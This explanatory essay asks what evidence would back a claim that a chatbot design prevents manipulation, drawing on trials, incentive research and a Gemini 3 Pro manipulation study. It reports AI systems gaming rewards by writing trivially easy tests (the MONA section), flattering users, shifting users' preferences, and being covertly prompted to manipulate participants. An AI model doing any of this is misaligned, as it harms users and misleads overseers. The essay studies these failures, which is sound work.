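# What evidence should back a claim that a system design prevents manipulation

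## What the claim can mean

Developers of conversational AI sometimes claim that their design prevents manipulation. They mean that some feature of the system keeps it from influencing users in ways they would object to, or from gradually pushing them towards an opinion, a purchase or a habit. The feature may be the system's architecture, a filter around it, or the user interface. "Manipulation" has several competing meanings and "prevents" has at least three, so evidence that settles one version of the claim may be irrelevant to another.

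Most of these systems run on a language model, a program that developers train on very large amounts of text to produce text, such as answers to questions. A company that offers a chatbot usually adds a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation and that the user normally does not see. The company may also add guardrails, which are components around the model that check, block or change its inputs or outputs. A guardrail can be as simple as a list of banned phrases, or it can be a second language model that screens each reply before the user sees it. Developers test guardrails by red-teaming, in which people or programs deliberately try to make them fail.

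### Influence and its kinds

For example, a bank's chatbot might talk with a customer, Ana, about moving her savings into a fund the bank sells. Influence is anything the chatbot does that changes what Ana believes, feels or chooses. It includes effects nobody planned, such as Ana giving up for the evening because a reply was slow.

If the chatbot sets out the fund's fees, its record and the risk of loss, and Ana weighs these and decides, it has persuaded her by reasons and evidence. Manipulation is influence that works by bypassing or weakening a person's capacity to reason. For example, the chatbot tells Ana that a good mother would have done this years ago, and she moves the money to get rid of the guilt. Deception causes a false belief, as when the chatbot tells her that the offer closes at midnight but there is no deadline. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive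 Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) treats deception as a special case of manipulation. The wider category is needed to cover cases like the guilt example, in which Ana need not believe anything false.

Coercion changes Ana's options without impairing her reasoning. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), which classifies influence between AI agents by the process it uses, describes coercion as threatening and imposing costs. If the chatbot threatens to freeze Ana's account unless she buys the fund, giving in may well be sensible. Nudging changes how the options are presented without removing any or changing their costs, as when the form opens with the fund already ticked.

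El-Sayed and colleagues use "persuasion" to cover both honest argument and manipulation, while other writers use it only for honest argument. A finding that a chatbot is "persuasive" therefore doesn't establish whether it argues honestly or manipulates.

The line between manipulation and rational persuasion is also less clear than the examples suggest, and the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls it contentious in practice. Nudges are the best-known disputed case. A surgeon who wants a patient to accept an operation can quote a 90% survival rate or a 10% fatality rate, and some evidence suggests that patients agree more readily when they hear the survival rate. Defenders of nudging argue that the surgeon has to present the figure one way or the other. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, replies that passengers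 on a crowded subway car also can't avoid bumping into each other, but this doesn't excuse a man who deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the door.

Whether a message is manipulative depends on its purpose as well as its form. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent that prompts someone to stand up. If the agent does this because her vital signs suggest a health risk, the prompt serves her. If the main reason is that an insurer requires compliance, it may be exploitative manipulation. The words on the screen could be identical, so a transcript would not distinguish the two cases. Klenk (2024) makes the point more generally in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, noting that "you promised to give it to me!" can be part of a guilt trip or a harmless conversation. This makes it hard to test a chatbot for manipulation by reading only its replies.

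### Process harm and outcome harm

El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish two ways in which influence can harm someone. Process harm occurs when the influence subverts the person's reasoning, whatever she then decides. Outcome harm occurs when the influence leaves her poorer, sicker or in danger.

Process harm and outcome harm can each occur without the other. An AI system might give someone sound reasons to eat more healthily and so trigger an eating disorder, which is outcome harm with no process harm. Ana's guilt might push her into a fund that does very well, in which case the chatbot has made her richer but still bypassed her judgement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, few philosophers, if any, defend the view that manipulation is wrong only when and because it harms its target. The more common view is that other considerations can defeat or outweigh a presumption against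 manipulation, for instance when a friend manipulates a woman to keep her from going back to an abusive partner.

A designer could promise to prevent harm from the process of manipulation or from its outcomes. El-Sayed and colleagues focus on process, partly because outcomes depend heavily on the individual. For example, advice to count calories can help one user reach a healthy weight but harm another who is already underweight. The EU's AI Act puts more weight on outcomes, tying its ban to significant harm.

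Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) measured both sides in a trial with 10,101 people. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, they hold that manipulation always does process harm because it tries to subvert deliberation. That seems too strong for attempts that fail. If Ana laughs at the line about good mothers and closes the window, her reasoning is intact. There is still a practical reason to count failed attempts, since the system's conduct is what testers can reliably observe before release. But a designer who promises "no process harm" should say whether a failed attempt breaks the promise.

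### Four axes

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) finds no agreed definition of manipulation and describes four axes along which notions of it vary.

- **Incentive.** A system has an incentive for a behaviour if that behaviour raises its reward, or lowers its error, during training. A video recommender whose training rewards watch time may have an incentive to make its viewers more predictable.
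- **Intent.** A system has intent if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. Carroll and colleagues attach no claim about consciousness or moral status to this.
- **Covertness.** This is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her behaviour, beliefs or preferences.
- **Harm.** One test that they discuss asks whether the person would have been better off, on balance, without the system's action. The comparison is harder than it looks, because people change anyway. For a recommender, "without the system" could mean random videos, a list in order of date, a competitor's product or no platform at all.

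A system can score high on one axis and low on another. Early in training, a recommender may have a strong incentive to hook its viewers but too little data to plan how to do so or to succeed. A mathematics tutor that picks exercises to improve a pupil's results has a strong incentive to change what the pupil believes, and may plan several exercises ahead, but it does the pupil good. A subscription that takes one click to start and hours to cancel scores high on incentive and harm, but its victims often know what is happening to them. A system with random, untrained settings could by chance produce a thoroughly manipulative message without any incentive to do so.

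A design change that addresses one axis can leave the others unchanged. If a company stops rewarding its chatbot for keeping users online, that reduces the incentive to manipulate, but the underlying model may still reproduce guilt trips it learned from novels and web pages. A notice about how the chatbot works reduces covertness but doesn't prevent the guilt trips either.

### Three hard cases

Philosophers have tried to improve on a set of axes, and most of their accounts fall into a few families. One treats manipulation as hidden influence, which the person does not notice and could not easily notice. Another treats it as influence that bypasses conscious reasoning. Trickery accounts require an intention to induce a faulty belief, desire or emotion. Pressure accounts define manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion. Klenk defends an indifference account, on which influence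 is manipulative if it is meant to be effective and the method was not chosen in order to reveal reasons to the person.

Writers on AI also mix these elements. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) combines an intention to change a decision, an incentive to do so and some deniability. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines manipulation as exploiting vulnerabilities in judgement, often but not always in secret.

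The definitions differ on three cases: an adviser who states only true facts but chooses them to steer the listener, a chatbot that flatters without a goal, and a system that says it is trying to persuade. The last row of the table shows the effect of considering only the result.

| Definition | True facts, chosen to steer | Flattery with no goal | Declared persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | Yes, if the listener does not notice the selection | Yes, if its effect goes unnoticed; no, if the definition also requires intent | No, if the declaration covers the method too |
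| Bypassing conscious reasoning | No, since the listener reasons, though from a slanted sample | Yes, if warm feeling takes the place of judgement | Depends on the methods |
| Trickery | Yes, if the adviser means to leave a distorted picture | No | Only if the methods mislead |
| Pressure | No | No | Yes, if the system nags or shames |
| Indifference to reasons | Yes, if effect governs the selection | Only if the flattery has a function, such as winning approval | Yes, if the system uses whatever works |
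| Harmful outcome | Only if the listener ends up worse off | Only if the user ends up worse off | Only if the user ends up worse off |

Manipulation can rely entirely on true statements. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with someone who tries to keep a friend from flying by listing recent plane crashes, all of them real. Honest advisers also select what to say, because nobody can mention everything. The difference must be whether an adviser chooses facts for their relevance to the listener's decision or for their effect on it.

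Klenk suggests working out what the system would have told this user if it had aimed to reveal reasons, and comparing that with what it did tell her. A gap would be a sign of indifference. The idea is promising, but somebody has to write the ideal answer first, and people will disagree about it. El-Sayed and colleagues list cherry-picking among the features that contribute to AI persuasion. But their definition of rational persuasion requires relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence, and a cherry-picked set of facts could arguably meet it, so their account does not quite settle the case.

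Sycophancy is the tendency of AI systems to flatter or validate their users. If nobody intended the flattery and the system has no plan, whether it counts as manipulation depends on the definition. Akbulut and colleagues define manipulation as "deliberately" getting round someone's capacity to reason, which, read literally, excludes such flattery. El-Sayed and colleagues, whose framework that definition builds on, ask how a system's outputs are likely to affect a person's decision-making, so the flattery may qualify.

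Klenk's account falls in between. It excludes purely accidental influence, but a goal can be a function with no mind behind it. If a chatbot flatters because human raters approved of flattering answers during training, its flattery has a function other than revealing reasons. On this reading, flattery without a goal may be rare in systems trained on human approval. Another option is to attribute the fault to a designer's carelessness, which still requires a human mind but not an intention to mislead.

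Carroll and colleagues think covertness is probably a prerequisite for manipulation. They argue that someone who knows about the influence is being persuaded if they assent to it and coerced if they don't. The claim about coercion is hard to accept, because they take coercion to mean narrowing someone's acceptable choices to one, and a chatbot that nags doesn't do that. People ordinarily count nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips as manipulation, even though all three happen openly. Klenk adds the example of an estate agent who fills a house with the smell of fresh cookies for buyers who know why.

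What the claim means can also depend on what the system discloses. A banner saying that the assistant wants to sell a fund discloses its aim but not its methods. If a designer's definition of manipulation required only that the aim be hidden, adding the banner would end the manipulation even if the chatbot told Ana exactly the same things. Klenk also objects on moral grounds to defining manipulation as hidden, because this shifts part of the burden onto the victim, who has to learn to spot it.

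A designer who never says which definition in the table applies can explain away any test result. If a tester shows that the system slants facts, the designer can answer that every fact was true and nobody applied pressure. If the system flatters users, the designer can say the flattery was unintended, and if it nags them, that they had seen the banner. Each answer relies on a respectable definition, and together they leave no observation that could count against the claim.

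Counting all intentional influence as manipulation, as some writers propose, makes the definition too broad to help. The mathematics tutor would then be manipulating its pupils, and the claim that a design prevents manipulation would be false of nearly every useful system before any testing.

A better approach is to name the specific feature of the influence that worries people. The philosopher Anne Barnhill's view, as reported by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that for many practical purposes this matters more than agreeing on a definition. A tester can check a claim such as "no invented deadlines, no appeals to guilt, no fees left out" even while philosophers disagree about what manipulation is. The list has to be explicit, because dealing with one item doesn't necessarily deal with the others. Klenk points out that a disclaimer may work against hidden influence but do nothing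 about influence that bypasses reason.

### Structural, behavioural and outcome claims

"Prevents" can also mean different things, depending on whether the claim is structural, behavioural or about outcomes. A structural claim is that the system cannot do something because it lacks a necessary part or incentive. The bank might argue, for example, that its chatbot cannot exploit what Ana confided last week because it keeps no record of earlier conversations. A behavioural claim is that the system rarely or never does something, whether or not it could. The bank might claim that fewer than one reply in ten thousand appeals to guilt. Such an appeal is a manipulative cue, meaning a recognisable manipulative move in a reply. An outcome claim is that people are not moved in the way the design is meant to prevent. For example, customers who consult the chatbot might buy the fund no more often than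 customers who read a neutral leaflet.

Any of these may cover a single conversation or months of use. The observations that would refute them differ accordingly.

| Claim | Refuted for a single conversation if | Refuted for use over time if |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | The system once does what it supposedly cannot do. | Influence carries over between conversations by a route that the design supposedly closes. |
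| Behavioural | Manipulative cues turn up more often than the stated rate. | The rate of cues climbs above the stated rate as conversations lengthen or sessions add up. |
| Outcome | After one conversation, users differ from a control group by more than the stated margin, in the direction the design should prevent. | A gap of that size opens between users and a control group over weeks or months. |

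The control group, people who do not receive what is being tested, is needed because opinions and purchases change for many reasons. Without a stated rate, "rarely" is as vague as "manipulation" was, and so is "not moved" without a stated margin. A structural claim needs no such number and is the strongest of the three, because one clear counterexample refutes it.

Each claim may cover ordinary use only, or also use under attack, when somebody tries to turn the system against its users. The attacker might be a swindler who plants instructions in a web page that the chatbot consults, or a sales manager who rewrites the system prompt. The same observations in the table refute the claim in either case, but a claim about use under attack can also be refuted by observations that an attacker brings about. For example, guilt trips that only a determined tester could extract don't refute a behavioural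 claim about ordinary use, but they do refute one about use under attack if the tester can extract them more often than the stated rate. An outcome claim about use under attack fails if the subverted system moves its users by more than the margin. A structural claim fits badly with a restriction to ordinary use, because claiming that a system cannot manipulate users as long as nobody tries to make it do so is hard to distinguish from claiming that it does not manipulate them.

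Evidence for one kind of claim only partly supports another. A true structural claim implies the matching behavioural claim only for conduct that requires the missing part. A chatbot without memory, for example, can still invent a deadline. Claims about conduct and claims about outcomes don't imply each other. A chatbot may use none of the listed cues and still influence customers through its choice of true facts, while one that keeps appealing to guilt may influence nobody. Influence alone doesn't prove manipulation either, since good reasons also influence people. If Ana and others like her buy the fund more often after talking to the chatbot, the bank's outcome claim is false, but that doesn't settle whether the chatbot manipulated them.

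A testable claim might be that, over three months of ordinary use, fewer than one in ten thousand replies from the bank's chatbot invent a deadline, appeal to guilt or leave out a fee. This is much narrower than "our design prevents manipulation", and a tester with enough transcripts and the bank's list of fees could disprove it.

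## Arguments from a system's structure and incentives

A structural claim rests on two premises. One is that a particular kind of manipulation requires a certain component or incentive. The other is that the system lacks it. If both are true, the system cannot manipulate people in that way, so a developer who makes the claim has to supply evidence for both premises. This is easier for a component than for an incentive. An engineer can check whether a chatbot has a database of past conversations, but can't look up an incentive in the code.

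### A chatbot without memory

The blog post *Negative Guarantees* argues that designers should leave out the parts of a system that let a harmful pattern build up, so that there is less to monitor. It claims that a chatbot that carries no identity, emotional state or storyline from one session to the next would be "not architecturally capable of accumulating" dependence in its users. The post reports no experiment, and it concedes that harmful patterns may become harder to sustain but not impossible, that single conversations can still go wrong, and that monitoring remains essential.

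Showing that this chatbot carries nothing over between sessions does not rule out dependence. Even if dependence needs something that carries over, that something need not be in the chatbot. Suppose the bank's chatbot comforts Ana about her debts on Monday and keeps no record of the conversation. Ana remembers it, so she comes back on Tuesday expecting comfort, and she can bring the chatbot up to date in two sentences. She also meets the same character, because the model and its system prompt haven't changed, so for her purposes the chatbot has a lasting identity.

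Two randomised trials have compared chatbots with and without memory. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot kept nothing between sessions, another's received summaries of the earlier conversations, and the remaining participants' chatbot had a profile drawn from a questionnaire. Without memory, participants' sense of closeness to the chatbot rose by about 0.15 points a session. Memory did not detectably change that rate. The estimated difference was 0.03 points a session with a standard error of 0.03, and even two standard errors above that estimate, about 0.09, is smaller than the rise without memory. People who used the memoryless chatbot also ended the week less comfortable about asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice.

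Closeness is not the same as dependence, and five days is a short time. Every participant used some chatbot, so the trial can't separate the effect of the conversations from the effect of answering the same questions five times. Still, closeness grew even without memory. Memory may have affected other things. The number of personal disclosures per conversation rose by about 0.16 a session without memory and 0.25 with it, and people who had used the version with memory later accepted slightly more of the AI's plausible suggestions. Akbulut and colleagues treat both findings as exploratory. Leaving memory out might therefore limit disclosures and acceptance of the AI's suggestions, but these are not the benefits claimed in the argument.

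The other trial was longer. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) followed 2,028 British adults who talked to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. The researchers assigned memory at random and varied how strongly the chatbot sought a relationship, through humour, simulated emotion and claims of lived experience. Each week, participants rated how sad they were that the week's conversations were over. Across all conditions, the ratings rose by about 1.9 points a week on a 100-point scale, mostly because of a jump in the last week, when people were about to lose the chatbot.

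Memory had no detectable effect on most outcomes, although it made people see the chatbot as slightly more of a friend. The relationship-seeking manner had a larger effect, adding about 6 points to the sadness ratings compared with a relationship-avoiding manner. It also gave an impression of memory. Among participants whose chatbot had no memory, those with a relationship-seeking version rated it 13 points more personalised. On this evidence, a designer who removed the memory but kept the warm manner would have removed the wrong component. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), on teenagers' overreliance on companion chatbots, likewise treats shared history as one of several sources of attachment, alongside attentive replies and a stable personality.

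Leaving out memory also does nothing to prevent manipulation within a single conversation, which might last for weeks if the designer sets no limit and the user never closes the window.

The other premise, that the chatbot carries nothing over, is easier to check but still takes some work. The bank's chatbot might store no transcripts but still read Ana's customer file, where another program has saved a summary of Monday's chat. A tester can plant a distinctive fact in one session and look for traces of it in the next. Asking the chatbot what it remembers isn't enough, because the fact could affect which products it offers without appearing in a reply.

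Even if a chatbot stores nothing about its users, the company can still use their behavior to shape it. For example, a bank might run several versions of its chatbot, count how many customers come back to each over a month, and keep the version with the highest count. Information about what brings people back has then shaped the chatbot that everyone uses. Whether this is a problem depends on incentives, which are harder to reason about than what a system stores.

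### Incentives that are present, revealed or pursued

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) considers a news recommender that its designers judge by how accurately it predicts clicks. The recommender can become more accurate by learning what its readers like. It can also do so by changing its readership, either by shifting readers' interests towards topics that are easy to predict or by driving away people whose clicks are hard to predict. Changing the readership is an example of auto-induced distributional shift, in which a learning system changes the distribution of its own inputs. Accuracy rises in either case, so the accuracy figure alone can't show whether the recommender has improved or its audience has become more predictable.

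Krueger and colleagues separate three things that people run together when they say a system has an incentive:

- An incentive is **present** if the behaviour would improve performance on whatever measure the designers use.
- It is **revealed** to a learner if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would come to show the behaviour more often than chance. Otherwise it is hidden.
- The learner **pursues** it if it actually shows the behaviour.

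A recommender might do better in the long run if its readers developed narrower tastes, which gives it an incentive to narrow them. Training may not reveal this incentive if it only compares each recommendation with the click that immediately follows, because nothing connects today's article with next month's clicks. Even if training does reveal the incentive, the learner may fail to pursue it because the learner is too weak, had too little training, or was unlucky.

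The claim "our system has no incentive to manipulate" could mean that manipulation would not help the system meet its objective, that the system would never learn that it helps, or merely that the system has not manipulated anyone so far. Many designs aim to hide the incentive from the system rather than remove it, which is more fragile. A change to the training procedure can reveal a hidden incentive even if the stated objective stays the same. Carroll and colleagues, who include incentive among their four axes of manipulation, similarly argue that the objective alone often doesn't settle what incentives a system has, so an analyst needs to look at the whole training set-up.

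### A test with two random numbers

Krueger and colleagues built "unit tests" to find out which learning methods reveal such incentives. Each test is a problem so simple that a learner should pursue any incentive revealed to it.

In their first test, the learner predicts two random numbers at each step, and its loss is its squared error. Both numbers have a mean of 0, so the best prediction for each is 0. The second number always has a variance of 1. The first normally has variance v, but if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first has no variance at the next step, so a prediction of 0 for it is then exactly right.

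The expected squared error of a prediction equals the variance of the target plus the square of the gap between the prediction and the target's average. For the second number, the expected error is therefore 1 if the learner predicts 0 and about 1 + 0.25 = 1.25 if it predicts slightly more than 0.5. The higher prediction adds about 0.25 to the error now and removes v from the error on the first number one step later, so it lowers the total whenever v is greater than 0.25. If v is 1, a learner that always predicts 0 has a total expected error of 2 per step, while one that keeps its second prediction just over 0.5 soon has a total of only 1.25. If v is 0.1, always predicting 0 is better, with a total of 1.1 compared with 1.25. In the news recommender, the equivalent would be a worse recommendation today that makes the reader easier to predict tomorrow.

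Ordinary gradient descent, which adjusts each prediction to reduce the current error, passed the test. The benefit of manipulation comes one step later and on a different prediction, so the adjustment doesn't reward it. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, an established technique for tuning learners automatically. It runs many learners in parallel, scores them at intervals, and replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With this addition, the learners often failed the test, particularly in large populations with short intervals between scorings.

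Each learner's score was its loss on the last step of each interval. A learner whose second prediction happened to be above 0.5 one step earlier faced an easier problem on that last step, so it scored well and was copied. The loss function had not changed, and each learner was as short-sighted as before, but the selection process favored learners whose predictions made the next step easier.

Krueger and colleagues' other test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a learner plays against its own previous move. Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round, and cooperating earns a full point more in the next. A learner that considers only the current reward should defect. Plain learners did, but population-based training again produced failures. Q-learning, a textbook method of reinforcement learning (training by reward), also failed with no selection process around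 it, settling on cooperating most of the time in 10 of 30 runs. A Q-learner mostly repeats its last move, so in its records cooperation kept appearing next to the higher rewards that earlier cooperation had earned, and its estimates credited the current move. These failures needed a starting point that the researchers had picked for the purpose, so the rate of 10 in 30 is little guide to how common they would be elsewhere. The result does show that setting a learner to consider only the present reward does not guarantee that it will behave that way, which is relevant to any developer who argues that a chatbot "only optimises the current reply".

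### A remedy that worked only in the simple case

Krueger and colleagues also proposed a remedy called context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after it acts. If a learner sacrifices accuracy now to make the next step easier, a different learner gets the benefit, so the sacrifice no longer improves the first learner's score relative to the others.

In the unit tests, context swapping usually brought the unwanted behaviour down to nearly the level of the plain learners, but with ten learners and the shortest interval, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma still occurred as much as 20% of the time. With Q-learning, context swapping eliminated the failures.

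Krueger and colleagues then tried context swapping in a simulated news recommender with ten types of reader and ten types of article. The simulated readers are designed to become more interested in whatever topic the recommender puts at the top, and to use the service more if they like what they see. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also made the readers' interests drift faster and further. Adding context swapping had no significant effect on the drift. The researchers had doubted that it would suit this environment, because the copies of the environment start out identical but diverge as their readers change, so the best behaviour in one copy is no longer the best in another.

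A chatbot's users differ from the first day, so the assumption that broke in the simulation would be false from the start. The simulation can't be used to estimate how often real systems change their users to make them predictable, because drift was built into it. It does show that a remedy can pass a simplified test of its own mechanism and then fail when conditions become slightly more complicated.

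The bank that keeps whichever chatbot version brings customers back most often has built a similar outer selection process. It may choose among only three or four versions once a month, which is very weak selection compared with population-based training, and the experiments don't establish that this would produce manipulation. But the bank could no longer cite training on one reply at a time as proof that its chatbot has no incentive to hook customers. Training directly on users' approval makes such an incentive even more obvious.

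### Designs that remove the incentive

Later researchers have tried to remove the incentive to manipulate by design. Many of them use causal influence diagrams, which have arrows running from a system's action, through the things it affects, to its reward. The system can have an incentive to control a reader's preferences only if a chain of arrows runs from its action through those preferences to its reward. This makes the claim precise, but someone has to draw the diagram, and it is often unclear where a person's preferences stop and her beliefs begin.

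*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes a training objective that gives a system credit only for effects of its actions that do not pass through "delicate state". Delicate state is a part of the world that is easy to manipulate and for which it is hard to specify a good reward. People's political beliefs might be an example.

In their toy example, an agent has to fetch an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 point. The short route earns 10, but a person is blocking it, and the agent can clear the way by pushing them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and earns 10 points. The modified objective scores each plan as though the person were still on the path, whatever the agent does. Pushing therefore gains nothing, and the agent takes the long route for 1 point. If the person falls in by accident, however,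 the agent takes the short route. The modified objective removes the agent's incentive to push the person but gives it no incentive to keep them from falling in.

That indifference is the approach's main weakness when the delicate state is a human mind. Farquhar and colleagues reran the simulated news recommender, scoring it as though readers' tastes had stayed the same or had changed in some default way. Tastes drifted more slowly, with no meaningful loss of accuracy, but they still drifted. Even a recommender that chose topics at random caused some drift, because the simulated readers came to like whatever they saw. Context swapping looked effective at first but led to more drift in the end, because it made the recommender more accurate, and an accurate recommender shows people the same topics more often.

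Removing the incentive therefore protects people only if the delicate state is stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it seldom harm it. Farquhar and colleagues note that a single example can show that a state is unstable, but they see no good way to prove that one is stable. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people already live among competing influences. It is hard to say the same of attachment to a chatbot, since closeness rose over five days of ordinary advice.

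The method also requires the right causal diagram and some way to observe the delicate state, which is difficult when that state is a belief. Beyond a single step, experiments alone cannot identify the effects that the objective depends on, so the designer must use a simulation or add assumptions. Someone must also decide what counts as delicate, which is a moral decision.

An alternative is to give the system an incentive to leave people's preferences roughly where they would otherwise have been. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) train a model of users on past clicks and use it to predict how a new recommender would change them. They then penalise changes that depart from a set of "safe" ones. Their two reference points are the user's initial preferences and the preferences the user would have developed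 with a recommender that picks items at random, which stands in for having no recommender.

They tested this on simulated users. A recommender trained for long-term engagement scored 7.49 when its content was judged by users' preferences at the time, −0.08 by their original preferences, and −1.09 by the preferences they would have had with a random recommender. It had shifted users' preferences toward the content it offered. With the penalty, the three scores were 5.28, 6.21 and 4.57, so engagement fell moderately while the other two measures rose sharply. A short-sighted recommender with no penalty scored 5.71, 1.99 and 2.01. It shifted preferences less than the long-term one but still shifted them, which is further evidence against relying on short-sightedness alone.

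These gains are partly built in, because the evaluation used the same measures that training rewarded. They show that a designer can train a system to meet a chosen standard of acceptable change, but not whether a random feed is the right standard. A penalty of this kind would also apply to a system that changed someone's mind with a good argument. For that reason, Krueger and colleagues prefer a system with no incentive to change people's preferences over one with an incentive to preserve them.

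The method also assumes that the designer knows the rule users follow to choose among items, given their preferences, and it depends on how well the learned model of users matches real ones. In one comparison, that model gave an unpenalised recommender a total score of 7.17, when its true total was 3.36. The model still ranked the penalised system higher, so it might be good enough for choosing between two designs, but it would not support a claim that users' preferences shift by less than a stated margin.

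A developer who trains a system to satisfy its users, and infers that it has no incentive to work against them, is assuming that the users' preferences stay the same. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) sets out a formal model in which a person's preferences can change, partly because of what the AI does. The same action can then be good by her earlier preferences and bad by her later ones, or the reverse. The paper argues that existing alignment techniques may systematically reward questionable influence in such settings.

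### The same idea in language models

Most of this work concerns recommenders, but *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) tests a form of incentive removal on language models. It targets multi-step reward hacking, in which a system takes several steps to earn a high reward in a way its designers would not want. MONA trains the model on the immediate reward for each step, without counting rewards from later steps. To keep the model capable of useful plans, an overseer also scores how promising each step looks for the future. The overseer must not base that score on what actually happens later.

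In one experiment, a model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write trivially easy tests, which raised its measured reward while the quality of its code stayed low. When trained with MONA, it earned a lower measured reward but wrote much better code. In another experiment, where approval depended on outcomes, multi-step hacking could return even though the training was still short-sighted.

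At a given step, ordinary training gives a model an incentive to control the current and all later states and rewards. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA leaves an incentive to control only the current state, the current reward and the overseer's current approval. The model therefore has no incentive to act now to set up a reward several steps later, but it still has an incentive to make the overseer think well of what it is doing. If the overseer is a user who rates replies, this is an incentive to flatter the user. Farquhar and colleagues state that MONA cannot solve sycophancy within a single reply. MONA also does not guarantee that a model never carries out a multi-step hack, since it only stops training from rewarding one.

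### Turning premises into tests

Each of these designs protects people only under certain assumptions. Most of these assumptions can be tested, some of them easily.

| Design | An assumption it needs | An observation that would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| No memory between sessions | Nothing about the user reaches later sessions by another route | A fact planted on Monday changes the offers on Tuesday |
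| Context swapping | The copies of the environment stay alike | User groups drift apart during training |
| Path-specific objective | The delicate state is stable | A random or untrained system also shifts it |
| Penalty on preference shifts | The model of users predicts real people | Volunteers' preferences move further than the model forecast |
| MONA | The overseer's approval does not depend on actual outcomes | Sales or return visits feed into the approval score |

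A developer who publishes such a list has given outsiders something to attack, which a bare statement that manipulation is "architecturally impossible" does not.

If its premises are true, an argument from structure or incentives gives a reason to expect a result even in conditions that nobody has tested. Suppose the bank's chatbot has no access by any route to last week's conversation with Ana. Then it cannot bring up what she confided unless she mentions it again, and the same is true for every customer, however the conversation goes. No sample of transcripts could establish this. But the argument rules out only the use of those confidences, and the chatbot could still manipulate her in other ways.

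An argument from a system's structure can also stop holding when the system changes. A new memory feature would invalidate it, and a decision to pick versions by customer retention might too. Even an unchanged design may not be safe. Carroll and colleagues point out in their paper on characterising manipulation that a system's incentive to change people depends partly on its power to do so. If a model lacks that incentive only because influencing people is too difficult, a more capable model trained in the same way could have it.

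The argument also contains no rates or margins. For those, somebody has to examine the replies and follow the customers.

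## Measuring what a system does and what it does to people

Behavioural claims are about a chatbot's propensity, or how often it produces manipulative cues under stated conditions. Evaluators can measure this by examining its replies. Outcome claims are about its efficacy, or how much it changes customers' beliefs or actions compared with people in a control condition. Evaluators can measure this by following the customers.

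Propensity is a share of replies:

propensity = replies with at least one cue ÷ all replies

Suppose that of 1,000 replies from the bank's chatbot, 40 appeal to guilt, 25 invent a deadline, and 15 belong to both groups. Then 50 replies contain at least one cue, so the propensity is 5%.

Researchers often express efficacy as an odds ratio. The odds of an outcome are the number of people who show it divided by the number who don't, so:

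odds ratio = (yes with AI ÷ no with AI) ÷ (yes in control ÷ no in control)

If 300 of 1,000 customers buy the fund after talking to the chatbot and 200 of 1,000 buy it after reading a leaflet, the odds are 300/700 and 200/800, and the odds ratio is about 1.7. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference. The odds ratio usually makes a difference look larger than the underlying shares do. Here the chatbot's customers buy 1.5 times as often as the leaflet's readers.

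### The Gemini 3 Pro trial

In a trial that Google DeepMind published in March 2026, Akbulut and colleagues measured both what a system does and what it does to people. They tested Gemini 3 Pro, a Google language model, on 10,101 people: 3,749 in the US, 3,590 in the UK and 2,762 in India. Participants rated their opinion on a topic from 0 to 100, learned more about the topic, and then rated their opinion again.

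About a third of the participants learned by turning over cards on a screen. The rest talked to Gemini for at least five turns. Under "explicit steering", Gemini's system prompt contained a covert goal and instructions to use particular manipulative cues. Under "non-explicit steering", the prompt contained a covert goal and instructions not to deceive the participant or invent misinformation, but no instruction to use the cues.

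The trial covered three domains:

- **Public policy.** Gemini argued for or against a proposal, such as letting police use live facial recognition in public. Participants could then sign a petition and donate part of their bonus payment to a campaign group.
- **Finance.** Participants divided a hypothetical sum, $1,000 in the US, between a steady fund and a risky one. They could then ask to see a financial adviser, and could keep a small extra bonus or invest it in the strategy they had chosen.
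- **Health.** Participants chose between two food supplements, one stronger and one with fewer risks. They could then ask to consult a health adviser and give up some of their bonus for a trial supply.

The researchers had invented the campaign groups, funds and supplements, but participants learned this only at the end, so they believed they were spending real money.

The study measured two belief outcomes. Participants who started out neutral or on Gemini's side counted as having strengthened their belief if they moved at least half of the remaining distance to Gemini's end of the scale. Someone who began at 40 and heard arguments against a policy would have to reach 20 or lower. Participants who started on the other side counted as having flipped if they crossed the midpoint.

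The table gives odds ratios relative to the cards, with explicit steering first and non-explicit steering second. An asterisk marks a difference from the cards that stayed significant after the researchers corrected for multiple tests.

| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthened belief | 1.46\* / 1.39\* | 4.76\* / 3.53\* | 1.04 / 0.73\* |
| Flipped belief | 2.10\* / 1.83\* | 3.44\* / 3.05\* | 1.42\* / 0.79 |
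| Petition or advice | 1.34\* / 1.25\* | 1.20 / 1.16 | 1.07 / 1.05 |
| Money | 1.25 / 1.25 | 1.52\* / 1.38\* | 1.16 / 1.02 |

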